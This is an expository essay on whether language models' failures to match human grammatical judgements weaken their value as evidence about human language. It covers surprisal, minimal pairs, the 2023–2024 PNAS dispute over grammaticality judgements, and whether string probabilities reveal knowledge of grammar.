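# What language models' failures to match human language show about their value as linguistic evidence

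## How a language model can be evidence about human language

A language model, the kind of system that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, predicts the next piece of a text. Since the mid-2010s, linguists and cognitive scientists have tested these models with the kinds of sentence they also put to people, to find out whether learning from text produces anything like a speaker's grammar. A model may match human judgements on one construction but, on another, prefer a sentence that every speaker rejects. It may also learn an invented rule that no human language seems to have. Some linguists conclude from such mismatches that the models have no bearing on the study of human language. Others think that the tests were poor, that the comparison with people was unfair, or that the conclusion goes well beyond the evidence.

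### Prediction, surprisal and minimal pairs

Training starts with software that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this step over an enormous body of text, which for Meta's Llama 2 came to two trillion tokens. Nobody supplies a grammar or labels the nouns. A model trained only this way is called a base model. Chatbots are trained further to follow instructions and answer questions.

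Since the model gives a probability to each next token, it also gives one to any whole string: multiply the probabilities of the tokens, each given the ones before it. Researchers usually work with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

Less expected words have higher surprisal. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

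Rare words and odd topics raise surprisal just as bad grammar does, so high surprisal on a single sentence is very weak evidence that the sentence is ungrammatical. Researchers usually address this by comparing minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, one grammatical and one not. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built about 350,000 such pairs from templates and tested only whether a model gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher probability.

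To test a model on the pair "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", a researcher feeds it the first five words and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is". If these are 0.04 and 0.01, the surprisals are about 4.6 and 6.6 bits, and the model passes by two bits. The item is harder than it looks because the singular noun "cabinet" is right beside the verb, while the plural subject is further back. Futrell and Mahowald point out in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2025) that a system that only counted sequences of up to four words would never connect "keys" with the verb. A model might still pass because it favours "are" everywhere, so the researcher also runs the matching sentence with "key", where "is" should be more probable.

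On items of this kind, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the grammatical verb the higher probability every time the subject was plural and 79% of the time when it was singular. Futrell and Mahowald compare this with a human score of 85%, from an online experiment in which Marvin and Linzen showed people both sentences and asked which was more acceptable. Because people make agreement errors too, Marvin and Linzen did not treat the human score as a ceiling. They thought the pattern of errors was worth comparing, because if people and a model go wrong in similar places, they may be using similar representations.

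### What speakers know, and how children come to know it

Linguists cannot observe a speaker's grammar directly. They want to know whether a sentence is grammatical, meaning that it obeys the rules of the speaker's grammar, but they can collect only judgements of its acceptability, meaning how good it sounds to the speaker. "The rat the cat the dog chased bit escaped" breaks no rule of English but sounds dreadful. Word frequency, length, plausibility and the limits of memory all affect how a sentence sounds, so linguists infer the grammar from judgements that have several causes.

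Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) gave linguists their standard distinction between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of the language, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion, with limited memory, wandering attention and occasional slips of the tongue. A reader who gives up on the sentence about the rat has failed in performance, but a linguist can still credit that reader with the competence to understand it. It is less clear whether a model's errors can be excused in the same way. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, suggests that the nearest parallel would be a model that contains the right computation but also a competing one that sometimes determines the output. Researchers can look for such cases by altering a model's internal states and observing what changes.

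Language models can also be evidence about how people acquire a grammar. Imagine a learner who has met "I saw the key to the cabinets" and many sentences like "The key is on the table", but never a sentence in which other words separate the subject from its verb. Everything this learner has met fits both the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun before it. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data, and every learner must have some. Futrell and Mahowald describe work in which Ahuja and colleagues trained neural networks on English-like text with this gap. The networks preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table", as people do.

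In generative linguistics, the school Chomsky founded, the child's inductive bias is a universal grammar, a set of innate, language-specific constraints on the grammars a child can acquire. The main argument for it is the poverty of the stimulus. The speech children hear is compatible with many grammars, yet they arrive at the right one quickly and with little variation, so they must bring something to the task that the input does not contain. This argument establishes only that children have an inductive bias, which few people deny. Generative linguists make the more contested claim that this bias is specific to language rather than, say, a general preference for simple patterns.

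### The exchange of 2023

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, a manuscript posted online in 2023, the psychologist Steven Piantadosi wrote that the success of language models undermines "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". The models learn by predicting text. Their designers built in none of the principles that generative linguists had called necessary, such as the rules governing what a pronoun can refer to, yet the models produce long stretches of grammatical English. Piantadosi concluded that such principles need not be innate, and that the models are themselves theories of language, better than any that generative linguistics offers. The published chapter, Piantadosi (2024), keeps the title and the thesis, though in its opening summary he writes more modestly of undermining "strong claims".

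Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) firmly dismissed the models in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, an essay in the *New York Times* of 8 March. They wrote that a child builds a grammar from "minuscule data", whereas these programs take in hundreds of terabytes. They also argued that the programs learn real languages and humanly impossible ones equally easily, and that they predict but do not explain. They guessed, without reporting a test, that a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Piantadosi replied that current models interpret the sentence correctly.

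Linguists answered Piantadosi quickly. The first version of *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* (Katzir, 2023) is dated 17 March, nine days after the *Times* essay. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, stressed that people acquire language from several orders of magnitude less data than the models need.

The case against using language models as evidence about human language combines two separate objections. The first is that a model is an engineering product built to predict, and so is the wrong kind of thing to teach us about it. Chomsky told Millière that in principle the models "can tell us nothing about language". If this is right, it would hold even if a model agreed with speakers about every sentence ever written, and no experiment could strengthen or weaken it. The second is that models get wrong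 what people get right. This objection depends on experimental results, which can change.

### Theory, proof of learnability, model system

How much a failure matters also depends on what the linguist wants from the model. Piantadosi wants a theory. To explain how a mass of fitted numbers could be one, Piantadosi imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance, r, or with the square of distance. The physicist writes a single formula that covers both possibilities,

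F = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²),

and finds the value of α that best fits the measurements. If α comes out near 0, the inverse-square law has won. Fitting the parameter has decided between two theories. Training a language model does the same with billions of parameters, on this account, and picks out of a vast space of possible theories of language the one that best predicts text.

Language models are trained on text, which is a record of performance. Millière reports an argument from the philosopher Gabe Dupre that if competence and performance differ greatly, a system fitted to performance may reveal little about competence. Many linguists outside the generative tradition deny that the two differ greatly. Still, failures to match human language most threaten the use of a model as a theory of human language, because anyone who offers a model as such a theory claims that it gets human language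 right.

A more modest use of a language model is to prove that something can be learned. If a linguist claims that no learner could acquire a certain pattern without a certain innate constraint, a model that acquires the pattern without the constraint is a counterexample, however little it resembles a child. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, compare this with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counter on a grid and moved them by a rule that represented a mild preference, for instance that a third of a counter's neighbours be of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate districts. Although counters are not much like families looking for a house, the model is evidence against the belief that only strong prejudice or systematic discrimination can produce segregation. It does not show how any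 real city became segregated. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly explanation, in contrast with a how-actually explanation, which identifies the actual mechanism.

A proof of learnability applies to children only if the model's input was no richer than a child's in relevant respects. Millière estimates that GPT-3 and GPT-4 received four to five orders of magnitude more input than a child does, which is why researchers interested in acquisition train much smaller models on much less text. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, treat a model as a stand-in for a theory in which the learner has few biases specific to language, but caution that the model may differ from that theory in important ways. They judge the help that models currently give to be "quite limited".

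Finally, linguists can use a model much as biologists use fruit flies, to generate hypotheses about a system that is harder to study. Futrell and Mahowald defend this use and cite vision research as a precedent. Neural networks that engineers built to classify photographs developed edge detectors in their early layers, and their later layers responded in ways that corresponded to later stages of visual processing in the primate brain. Models also permit experiments that no one could run on a child. Researchers can delete every instance of a construction from a model's training text and see whether the model learns the construction anyway. The outcome is a hypothesis about people. Relating the model to people requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects something measurable in the model, such as surprisal, to something people do, such as slowing down as they read.

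### The argument from failure

The reasoning that leads from a model's mistakes to its irrelevance has a simple form:

1. People do X: they judge, learn or process some kind of sentence in a certain way.
2. The language model does not do X.
3. A system that does not do X is not informative about human language.
4. Therefore the language model is not informative about human language.

Premise 3 often goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. X can also be something people cannot do. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) start from the claim that children cannot acquire rules that depend on the linear order of words. They say that models learn such "impossible" languages as well as possible ones, and that this "renders LLMs uninformative about the cognitive structures children use". *Biasless Language Models Learn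 Unnaturally* (2025) draws a milder conclusion, that failures to capture what people learn well reduce the models' value as models of cognition. This conclusion is harder to reject, because it is much easier to show that the models lose some value than that they have none.

One reply is that the test measured something other than knowledge of the language, so premise 2 is unproven. Many tests ask a chatbot directly whether a sentence is grammatical, which requires a metalinguistic judgement, an explicit answer to a question about language. Lupyan's commentary *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) notes that children talk in sophisticated ways before they can make such judgements. Perhaps a model can also know a language without being able to make them.

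The comparison may also have been uneven. People may have had practice or clearer instructions, or the experimenter may have excused human errors as lapses of performance while counting every error by the model against its competence. Millière calls this last habit "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for measuring other creatures and machines against an inflated picture of human ability. An uneven comparison can also favour the model, most obviously when it was trained on thousands of times more words than any child will hear.

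The remaining reply is to accept both observations and reject premise 3 for the use in question. A model that fails on the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog may still be proof that agreement is learnable, and may still give researchers an idea for a good experiment. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their answer to 25 commentaries on their earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) add that critics too often treat the shortcomings of today's research as permanent. These points do little to defend someone who offers the model as a theory. Piantadosi defends that use by asking how rival theories perform. A sentence that a model gets wrong cannot decide between two theories until the other theory has been tested on the same sentence, and Piantadosi complains that generative linguists seldom have a working implementation to test.

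## Asking models whether a sentence is grammatical

Linguists find out which sentences speakers accept by asking them, and chatbots can be asked in the same way. In late 2022 and early 2023, three researchers asked models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. The models did only a little better than chance, and the researchers concluded that such models could not serve as theories of human language. The journal *PNAS* published the study in December 2023. In August 2024 it published a reply, in which five other researchers used the same sentences to argue that the models' judgements resemble people's, along with a rejoinder from the original three. All the models in this exchange are long superseded, but researchers still disagree about how to test a model.

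### Eighty sentences, ten times each

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) tested eight phenomena of English, using five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. Several of the phenomena come from research on sentences that fool people. In "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves", the pronoun should agree with "foreman", but the plural "miners" is nearer. "Last month more couples had their second child than Sandra's sister did" sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. The ungrammatical centre embeddings, which place one clause in the middle of another, each lack a verb, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased escaped". Other items tested word order, such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers counted as ungrammatical.

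The prompt was "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?", followed by the sentence. Each model received every sentence ten times, in random order, for a total of 800 answers per model. Two of the models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were versions of GPT-3, and the third was ChatGPT as of February 2023. None was a base model, because OpenAI had trained all three further to follow instructions. For two of them, this training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences online. Each speaker saw the ten sentences for a single phenomenon ten times each.

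The models were right 57.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. They also said "yes" 74.7% of the time, although only half of the sentences were grammatical. Together these two figures determine how the models did on each half. If g is the share of grammatical sentences that a model accepts, and u the share of ungrammatical sentences that it rejects, then

accuracy = (g + u) / 2

share of yes-answers = (g + 1 − u) / 2

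Adding and subtracting these gives g = accuracy + yes-share − 1/2 and u = accuracy − yes-share + 1/2. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation.

| Model | Correct overall | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences accepted | Ungrammatical sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 16.5% |
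| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% |
| All three | 57.2% | 74.7% | 81.9% | 32.5% |

text-davinci-003 came close to answering "yes" every time, which would mean accepting all the grammatical sentences and rejecting none of the ungrammatical ones. The models rejected ungrammatical sentences more often than chance only when the sentences had agreement errors, such as "the keys to the cabinet is". People did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

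The models' answers were also unstable. When a sentence was repeated ten times, a model gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times on average, where the maximum possible was five. On ungrammatical sentences, one answer from text-davinci-002 did not help to predict the next. People were more consistent on these sentences, and their accuracy and consistency improved with repetition. Dentella and colleagues considered the instability especially damaging because a program does not get tired or distracted, and so should be at least as consistent as a person.

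The instability is weaker evidence than the errors. At default settings, the software picks an answer at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, and each answer is an independent draw, it will contradict its previous answer 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, even though nothing in the model has changed. Dentella and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that randomness may affect how a model words an answer but should never affect whether the answer is yes or no. That is a reasonable requirement for a product, but as evidence about grammar, the switching shows only that the model was unsure.

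They concluded that the results are incompatible with treating the tested models as cognitive models of human language "at their current stage of development". Their explanation for the failures goes further. Chomsky held that whether a sentence is grammatical cannot depend on how probable it is, and they argued that these systems are "unable to master the distinction" because they work with probabilities. If that were why the models failed, later models trained to predict text should fail too.

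### The same sentences in pairs

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that the question tests both whether a model can tell good sentences from bad ones and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They therefore wrote a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences to make a minimal pair, and compared the probabilities that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 assigned to the sentences in each pair. The two models had scored 59% and 56% when asked, but on seven of the eight phenomena they assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence every time or nearly every time.

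The exception was centre embedding, on which people in the original study had also done badly, with 47.1% correct. The measure, total surprisal, may have handicapped the models here, because the ungrammatical version is one verb shorter. Dentella and colleagues also interpreted the human and model results inconsistently. They attributed people's mistakes mainly to performance, but took the models' chance-level acceptance of grammatical centre embeddings as a sign that the models lacked competence.

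Hu and colleagues also compared the models' surprisal with the human answers, sentence by sentence. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003, so surprisal accounts for about 55% and 45% of the variation in how often people accepted a sentence. This relationship is substantial, but some of it comes from models and people both separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. That alone would produce a correlation, even if the models could not predict which of two ungrammatical sentences people would accept less often.

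The human data also cast doubt on the researchers' labels. On the sentences about pronouns, one group of participants agreed with the labels and another accepted every sentence, perhaps because they use "themselves" for one person. For adverb order, 43% accepted sentences like the one about Gary. The original study had scored these answers as mistakes, but Hu and colleagues are surely right that many of them reflect real differences between speakers. Those differences do not explain all of the models' errors, however. For superfluous pronouns, participants agreed with the labels almost perfectly, and the models still did worse on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones, as they did on every phenomenon.

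Finally, Hu and colleagues noticed that the people, unlike the models, had been told to press C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. They reran the test with this instruction in the prompt. Text-davinci-003 lost its bias towards "yes" and text-davinci-002 kept it, but both still performed near chance. Two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than people. The original wording therefore partly explains text-davinci-003's bias, but not the poor judgement of both older models. The case for crediting those two models with knowledge of which sentences are grammatical rests on their probabilities alone.

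### What answering the question requires

Two of the five, Hu and Levy, had already compared the methods in detail in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They use the example "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the model's probabilities for "is" and "are" straight after the phrase, or can quote the phrase to the model, ask what word is most likely to come next, and compare the two probabilities after the question. Both methods would give the same figures if the model could report its own predictions perfectly, but it may not be able to.

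Hu and Levy tested six models, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on four tasks. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judge single sentences, and say which of two sentences was better. For each task, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and tried three ways of asking the models. Direct measurement nearly always did best. The models' answers matched the direct measurements less closely as the task and the wording moved further from next-word prediction.

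The task with two sentences is the most useful for the *PNAS* dispute because it lets the model compare the sentences, as direct measurement does by comparing their probabilities. A model that judges single sentences may score worse only because it lacks that comparison. All the models that had performed above chance on single sentences improved when they were given both, but direct measurement still scored higher. However, Hu and Levy gave the models no worked examples, and in a small follow-up in Mandarin Chinese, asking scored 80% and direct measurement 60%.

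Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to questions as its performance. Katzir had rejected any such distinction for language models. A person who stumbles over a sentence can try again with more time, but extra time does not help a model whose probabilities are fixed, so in Katzir's view its errors are errors of competence. Hu and Levy point out that models often correct their errors when the prompt contains a few examples or when they write out their reasoning before answering.

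Developmental psychologists have faced the same problem with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that these demands would lower the performance of weaker models more, as they do with younger children. They tested 13 base models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, on minimal pairs from a standard benchmark and from the *PNAS* exchange. They directly compared the probabilities each model gave the two sentences, and also asked the model which sentence was more grammatically correct, with "1" or "2" as the answer.

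Direct measurement generally gave better results than asking, and its advantage was smaller in larger models. The statistical evidence for this shrinking gap was weak for grammar (p = 0.046) and stronger for word prediction. On grammar, two of the five model families stayed close to chance at every size when asked. Hu and Frank also tested word prediction in a single model throughout its training. Its direct predictions became good early, while its answers to questions about them kept improving for much longer.

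This cannot simply explain the 2023 failures, because the models in the original study had been through instruction training and Hu and Frank's had not. Base models seem barely able to make explicit judgements. *Large language models have learned to use language* reports that models become able to separate grammar from meaning on request after further training on quite a small set of instructions and answers that includes no grammaticality judgements. If this preliminary result holds, such training probably teaches a model to use knowledge it already had. The models in the 2023 study would then have learned to answer questions, but not yet to answer this one well.

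Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that for a task demand to be discounted, it must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. They think the demand for explicit judgement meets both conditions when the capacity is keeping track of which sentences are grammatical. This seems right, but it means that whether a failure can be set aside depends on what one claims about the model. A model's failure to answer questions about agreement can be set aside if the claim is only that it has learned English agreement. It is harder to do so if the claim is that the model has human-like linguistic abilities in general, because adult speakers can answer such questions, and linguists build their theories on the answers.

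### One yardstick or two

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) accused their critics of a double standard, because people had judged single sentences while the models only had to rank two. They added that more than half of the sentences in the new test were not in the old one. Nobody had asked people to choose within these pairs either, so there was no matching human data to support the claim that the models were human-like.

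Judging a sentence is different from ranking it against another. A speaker can reject "Gary still perhaps drives to work" without hearing a better version first. A model might rank every pair correctly and still have no general boundary between good and bad sentences. Leivada and colleagues looked for a level of surprisal that would mark such a boundary and found none that worked well. Unlike comparisons within pairs, however, a single boundary makes no allowance for long sentences or rare words. The people also saw the sentences in a more helpful context than the models did. Each person repeatedly saw five good and five bad examples of one construction and could notice what distinguished them, while the models received all eight phenomena shuffled together.

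In *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a follow-up to their original study, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024) describe a "human-like paradox" in which defenders call the models human-like, yet say that a method that works well for humans is unsuitable for models. They had argued in the earlier study that if critics can dismiss any test that a model fails, the claim of human-like ability becomes unfalsifiable. This would be a serious problem if defenders objected to tests only after seeing the results. But comparing probabilities is a method older than the dispute, and models can fail it. Psychologists also routinely use different methods for infants and adults and still compare the two. A fair comparison needs similar demands on models and humans, which later work on nested sentences tried to arrange, and an argument that the two measurements bear on the same ability.

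Leivada and colleagues also objected to how Hu and colleagues had scored the replies. The models were supposed to answer C or N. Hu and colleagues counted the answer "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a C, which is hard to defend. They also left out the 4% of answers from the two older models that they could not read as either letter, although a person who replied that way would have failed the task. But the scoring affects the size of the result more than its direction. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were already near chance under the generous scoring, and the original researchers accept that the newer models do better.

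They also object to generalising from a single task, since a model that agrees with people in one test need not resemble them in general. Hu and colleagues did overreach when they inferred "human-like grammatical generalization capabilities" from 80 pairs and a set of correlations. The original researchers insist that their own claim was narrower and concerned only the judgements of the models they tested. If someone proposes a model as a theory of how speakers judge sentences, one clear failure refutes it as it stands, whereas one success cannot establish it, which also helps the original researchers' case. But the failure does not show that the model has not learned the grammar, so the first study went too far when it said that the models "have learned neither the relevant rules of grammar" nor the meanings of words.

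The remaining worry is that newer models had been trained on the test sentences. Dentella and colleagues put their sentences online before anyone tried them on GPT-4, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training text included them, which is a good reason for caution about GPT-4's score. This does not affect the result with minimal pairs, because the training text of the two models in that test ended in June 2021, more than a year before the study began. At most, that text could have included some of the sentences that the study borrowed from older research.

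### Newer models, asked the same question

The critics themselves ran the most informative test of GPT-4. In September 2023, for the follow-up study, Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Google's chatbot Bard the original question, using four of the eight phenomena. GPT-4 was right 80.3% of the time and people 76.1%. The complaint about John and Karen doesn't apply to this result, because the researchers used their own prompt and scoring. GPT-4 accepted 93.5% of the grammatical sentences, which implies that it rejected about 67% of the ungrammatical ones. People did better on the ungrammatical sentences and worse on the grammatical ones. GPT-4 was slightly less consistent, changing its answer from one repetition to the next 12.5% of the time, against 9.6% for people. When the researchers counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, they found no significant difference in accuracy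 between GPT-4 and people.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that the models are still not sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are, and that making them larger will probably not be enough. They add that the models had help that children lack, because human feedback tells them which sentences are wrong. This claim is poorly supported. Part of the evidence is ChatGPT-3.5's own description of how it was trained, and the feedback is meant to make answers more useful, not to teach grammar. Some difference between GPT-4 and people certainly remained. But a model trained to predict text had gone from rejecting about a third of the ungrammatical sentences to rejecting about two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier explanation that such systems cannot master the distinction. Exposure to the sentences could account for part of the improvement.

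Other results support the same conclusion. In *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*, Johnsen (2025) asked models including GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 to rate the acceptability of sentences, and they reliably distinguished good sentences from bad ones. The sentences included parasitic gaps, as in "Which letters did she burn without opening?", where "opening" can lack an object only because "burn" lacks one too. In an informal experiment, Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. Raters found GPT-5's sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", no more meaningful than those written by people. By then, models could also produce explicit grammatical analyses, which is much harder than judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

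These successes need to be interpreted as carefully as the failures. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models and found them accurate both when asked about grammaticality and when their probabilities were measured directly. If a model's answers were reports of its own knowledge, they should predict its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. A correct answer may therefore come from something other than the knowledge that guides the model's predictions, perhaps from what it has learned about which sentences people call wrong. Researchers who want to know what a model has learned about grammar may do better to examine its internal states. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses these states to sort sentences more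 accurately than probability does, with or without a pair to compare. This partly meets the rejoinder's demand for an absolute judgement, although the classifier makes the judgement rather than the model.

The score a model should get depends on the aim of the study. Hu and colleagues counted it in GPT-4's favour that it scored higher than people, while the critics objected that it rejected fewer bad sentences than people did. Both scored answers against the researchers' labels, which the human participants departed from about a quarter of the time on the four phenomena in the follow-up. A higher score is better if the aim is to show that a learner can acquire the rules of English from text. But for a theory of how speakers judge sentences, the model should accept the sentences with the missing verb about as often as people do, and a perfect score on the centre embeddings would count against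 it.

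## Whether sentence probabilities reveal knowledge of grammar

In the *PNAS* exchange, the case for the two older models was that they nearly always assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. An objection to this kind of evidence dates to *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where Chomsky pointed out that speakers accept "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as grammatical and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", though both were very unlikely to occur in English. He wrote that if word sequences were ranked by how closely they approximate English statistically, grammatical and ungrammatical ones would be mixed throughout the list.

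Ordinary slips produce the opposite mismatch. People quite often say things like "The key to the cabinets are on the table" because the nearby plural misleads them. Hardly anyone has reason to say that the key to some cabinets was too rusty to go into its keyhole, though that sentence is grammatical. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* notes that in such a pair, the ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more probable.

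### Katzir's duck

Katzir turned Chomsky's point into an argument against treating language models as theories of language. Speakers can tell what is unlikely from what is ungrammatical. He argued that a model relies only on likelihood, so it will generally choose a likely but ungrammatical continuation over an unlikely but grammatical one. In April 2023 he asked GPT-4 whether "are" or "destroys" better continues "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday". GPT-4 chose "are", although the subject is a single duck and only "destroys" is grammatical. Katzir allowed that later models might do better on such examples, but still held that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to ChatGPT and similar systems.

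Katzir meant the duck example as an illustration, and it is not a good test because it relies on an explicit question and changes several things at once. "Are" has the wrong number, but it is also one of the most common verbs in English, whereas "destroys" needs an object and a context in which a duck would destroy something. Comparing "are" with "is" would have changed little besides number.

One argument is that a system that deals in probabilities has no room for a separate notion of correctness. Futrell and Mahowald think this confuses modern models with the simple ones Chomsky had in mind in 1957, which tracked only short sequences of words. A probabilistic grammar, for instance, attaches probabilities to rules that build phrases inside phrases. Those rules give each sentence a probability and also determine which sentences the grammar can produce at all. Katzir himself accepts that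 a child might use probabilities to learn a grammar that contains none. So the fact that a model outputs probabilities does not settle whether it also distinguishes unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones, which has to be tested.

### Looking for a cut-off

Leivada, Günther and Dentella argued in their 2024 rejoinder that if surprisal reveals grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They took the pairs from the *PNAS* exchange, treated each sentence singly, and looked for the cut-off that sorted the most sentences correctly. The best cut-off was right 60% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003. This was better than guessing (p = 0.005 and p = 0.019), but hardly better than the 59% and 56% that the models had scored when asked for judgments. Measuring probabilities therefore lost almost all of its advantage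 when the sentences were not compared in pairs.

The three researchers then repeated the analysis with the 13 base models that Hu and Frank had tested, using the *PNAS* sentences and BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs. The best cut-offs classified sentences correctly between 55% and 61% of the time. This procedure favours the models, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the correct answers.

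However, no probabilistic model could pass this test on English as a whole. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025). Suppose a model assigns an ungrammatical sentence a probability of one in a billion. The probabilities of all possible sentences cannot add up to more than 1, so at most a billion sentences can be as probable as that. English has no longest sentence, so it has infinitely many grammatical ones, and all but at most a billion of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical sentence. The same would be true of a model that knew English grammar perfectly, as long as it allowed for people's mistakes.

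The sentences in the cut-off tests were short, so this proof does not explain the poor results by itself. A second study by the critics comes closer to an explanation. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, asked whether bad grammar leaves a distinctive mark on surprisal. They started with 50 sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending of each in four ways:

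- "cold beer", which is a rarer phrase but perfectly normal
- "water cold", which is ungrammatical
- "cold tears", which is an odd thing to crave
- "cold laptops", which nobody can drink

Leivada and colleagues predicted that if surprisal were a good stand-in for grammaticality, ungrammatical endings like "water cold" would raise it most. They tested eight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and in all eight, endings like "cold laptops" raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical endings did. Endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the ungrammatical endings in seven models, and more in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal to test grammar to judging whether a dish has too much salt by the diner's grimace, which works only if nothing else can be wrong with the dish.

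Nobody in this dispute denies that surprisal has many causes. But "water cold" had much higher surprisal than "cold beer" in every model, so bad grammar was one of them. Leivada and colleagues concede that the models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed sentences "to a good degree". Whether probabilities can reveal knowledge of grammar therefore depends on whether researchers can hold the other causes constant.

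### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues approach the problem by asking how sentences get into the text that models learn from. In their account, a writer has a message to express, m, and either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0). The probability of a string of words, s, is the sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over every message m and both values of g

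P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they express it with a mistake or without one, depending on the value of g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s.

Three assumptions keep the sum manageable. First, each message has exactly one grammatical form. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" mean much the same, so Hu and colleagues treat the choice between such phrasings as part of the message. Second, mistakes are rare, with a probability of about ε for any message. Third, each additional mistake makes a sentence much less likely. If a writer can go wrong in K different ways at each step, any particular single mistake has a probability of about ε/K, any particular combination of two about (ε/K)², and so on.

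A grammatical sentence nearly always comes from someone who meant exactly that and got it right, so its probability is roughly that of its message:

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m) ≈ P(m)

An ungrammatical sentence, s′, can come only from a mistake. Its likeliest source is a message, m′, whose correct form is one mistake away:

P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) · P(m′)

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives the difference between the two sentences:

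log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ [log P(m) − log P(m′)] + log(K/ε)

The last term is the penalty for the mistake, and it always favours the grammatical sentence. The bracket compares the probabilities of the two messages. In a true minimal pair the message is the same, so the bracket is zero and only the penalty remains. If ε is 1/100 and K is 10, then K/ε is 1,000, and the grammatical sentence is ahead by about 10 bits. But if the two sentences are unrelated, and the message behind the ungrammatical one is a million times more probable, the bracket is about −20 bits. The ungrammatical sentence is then ahead by about 10 bits, although the penalty for the mistake is unchanged.

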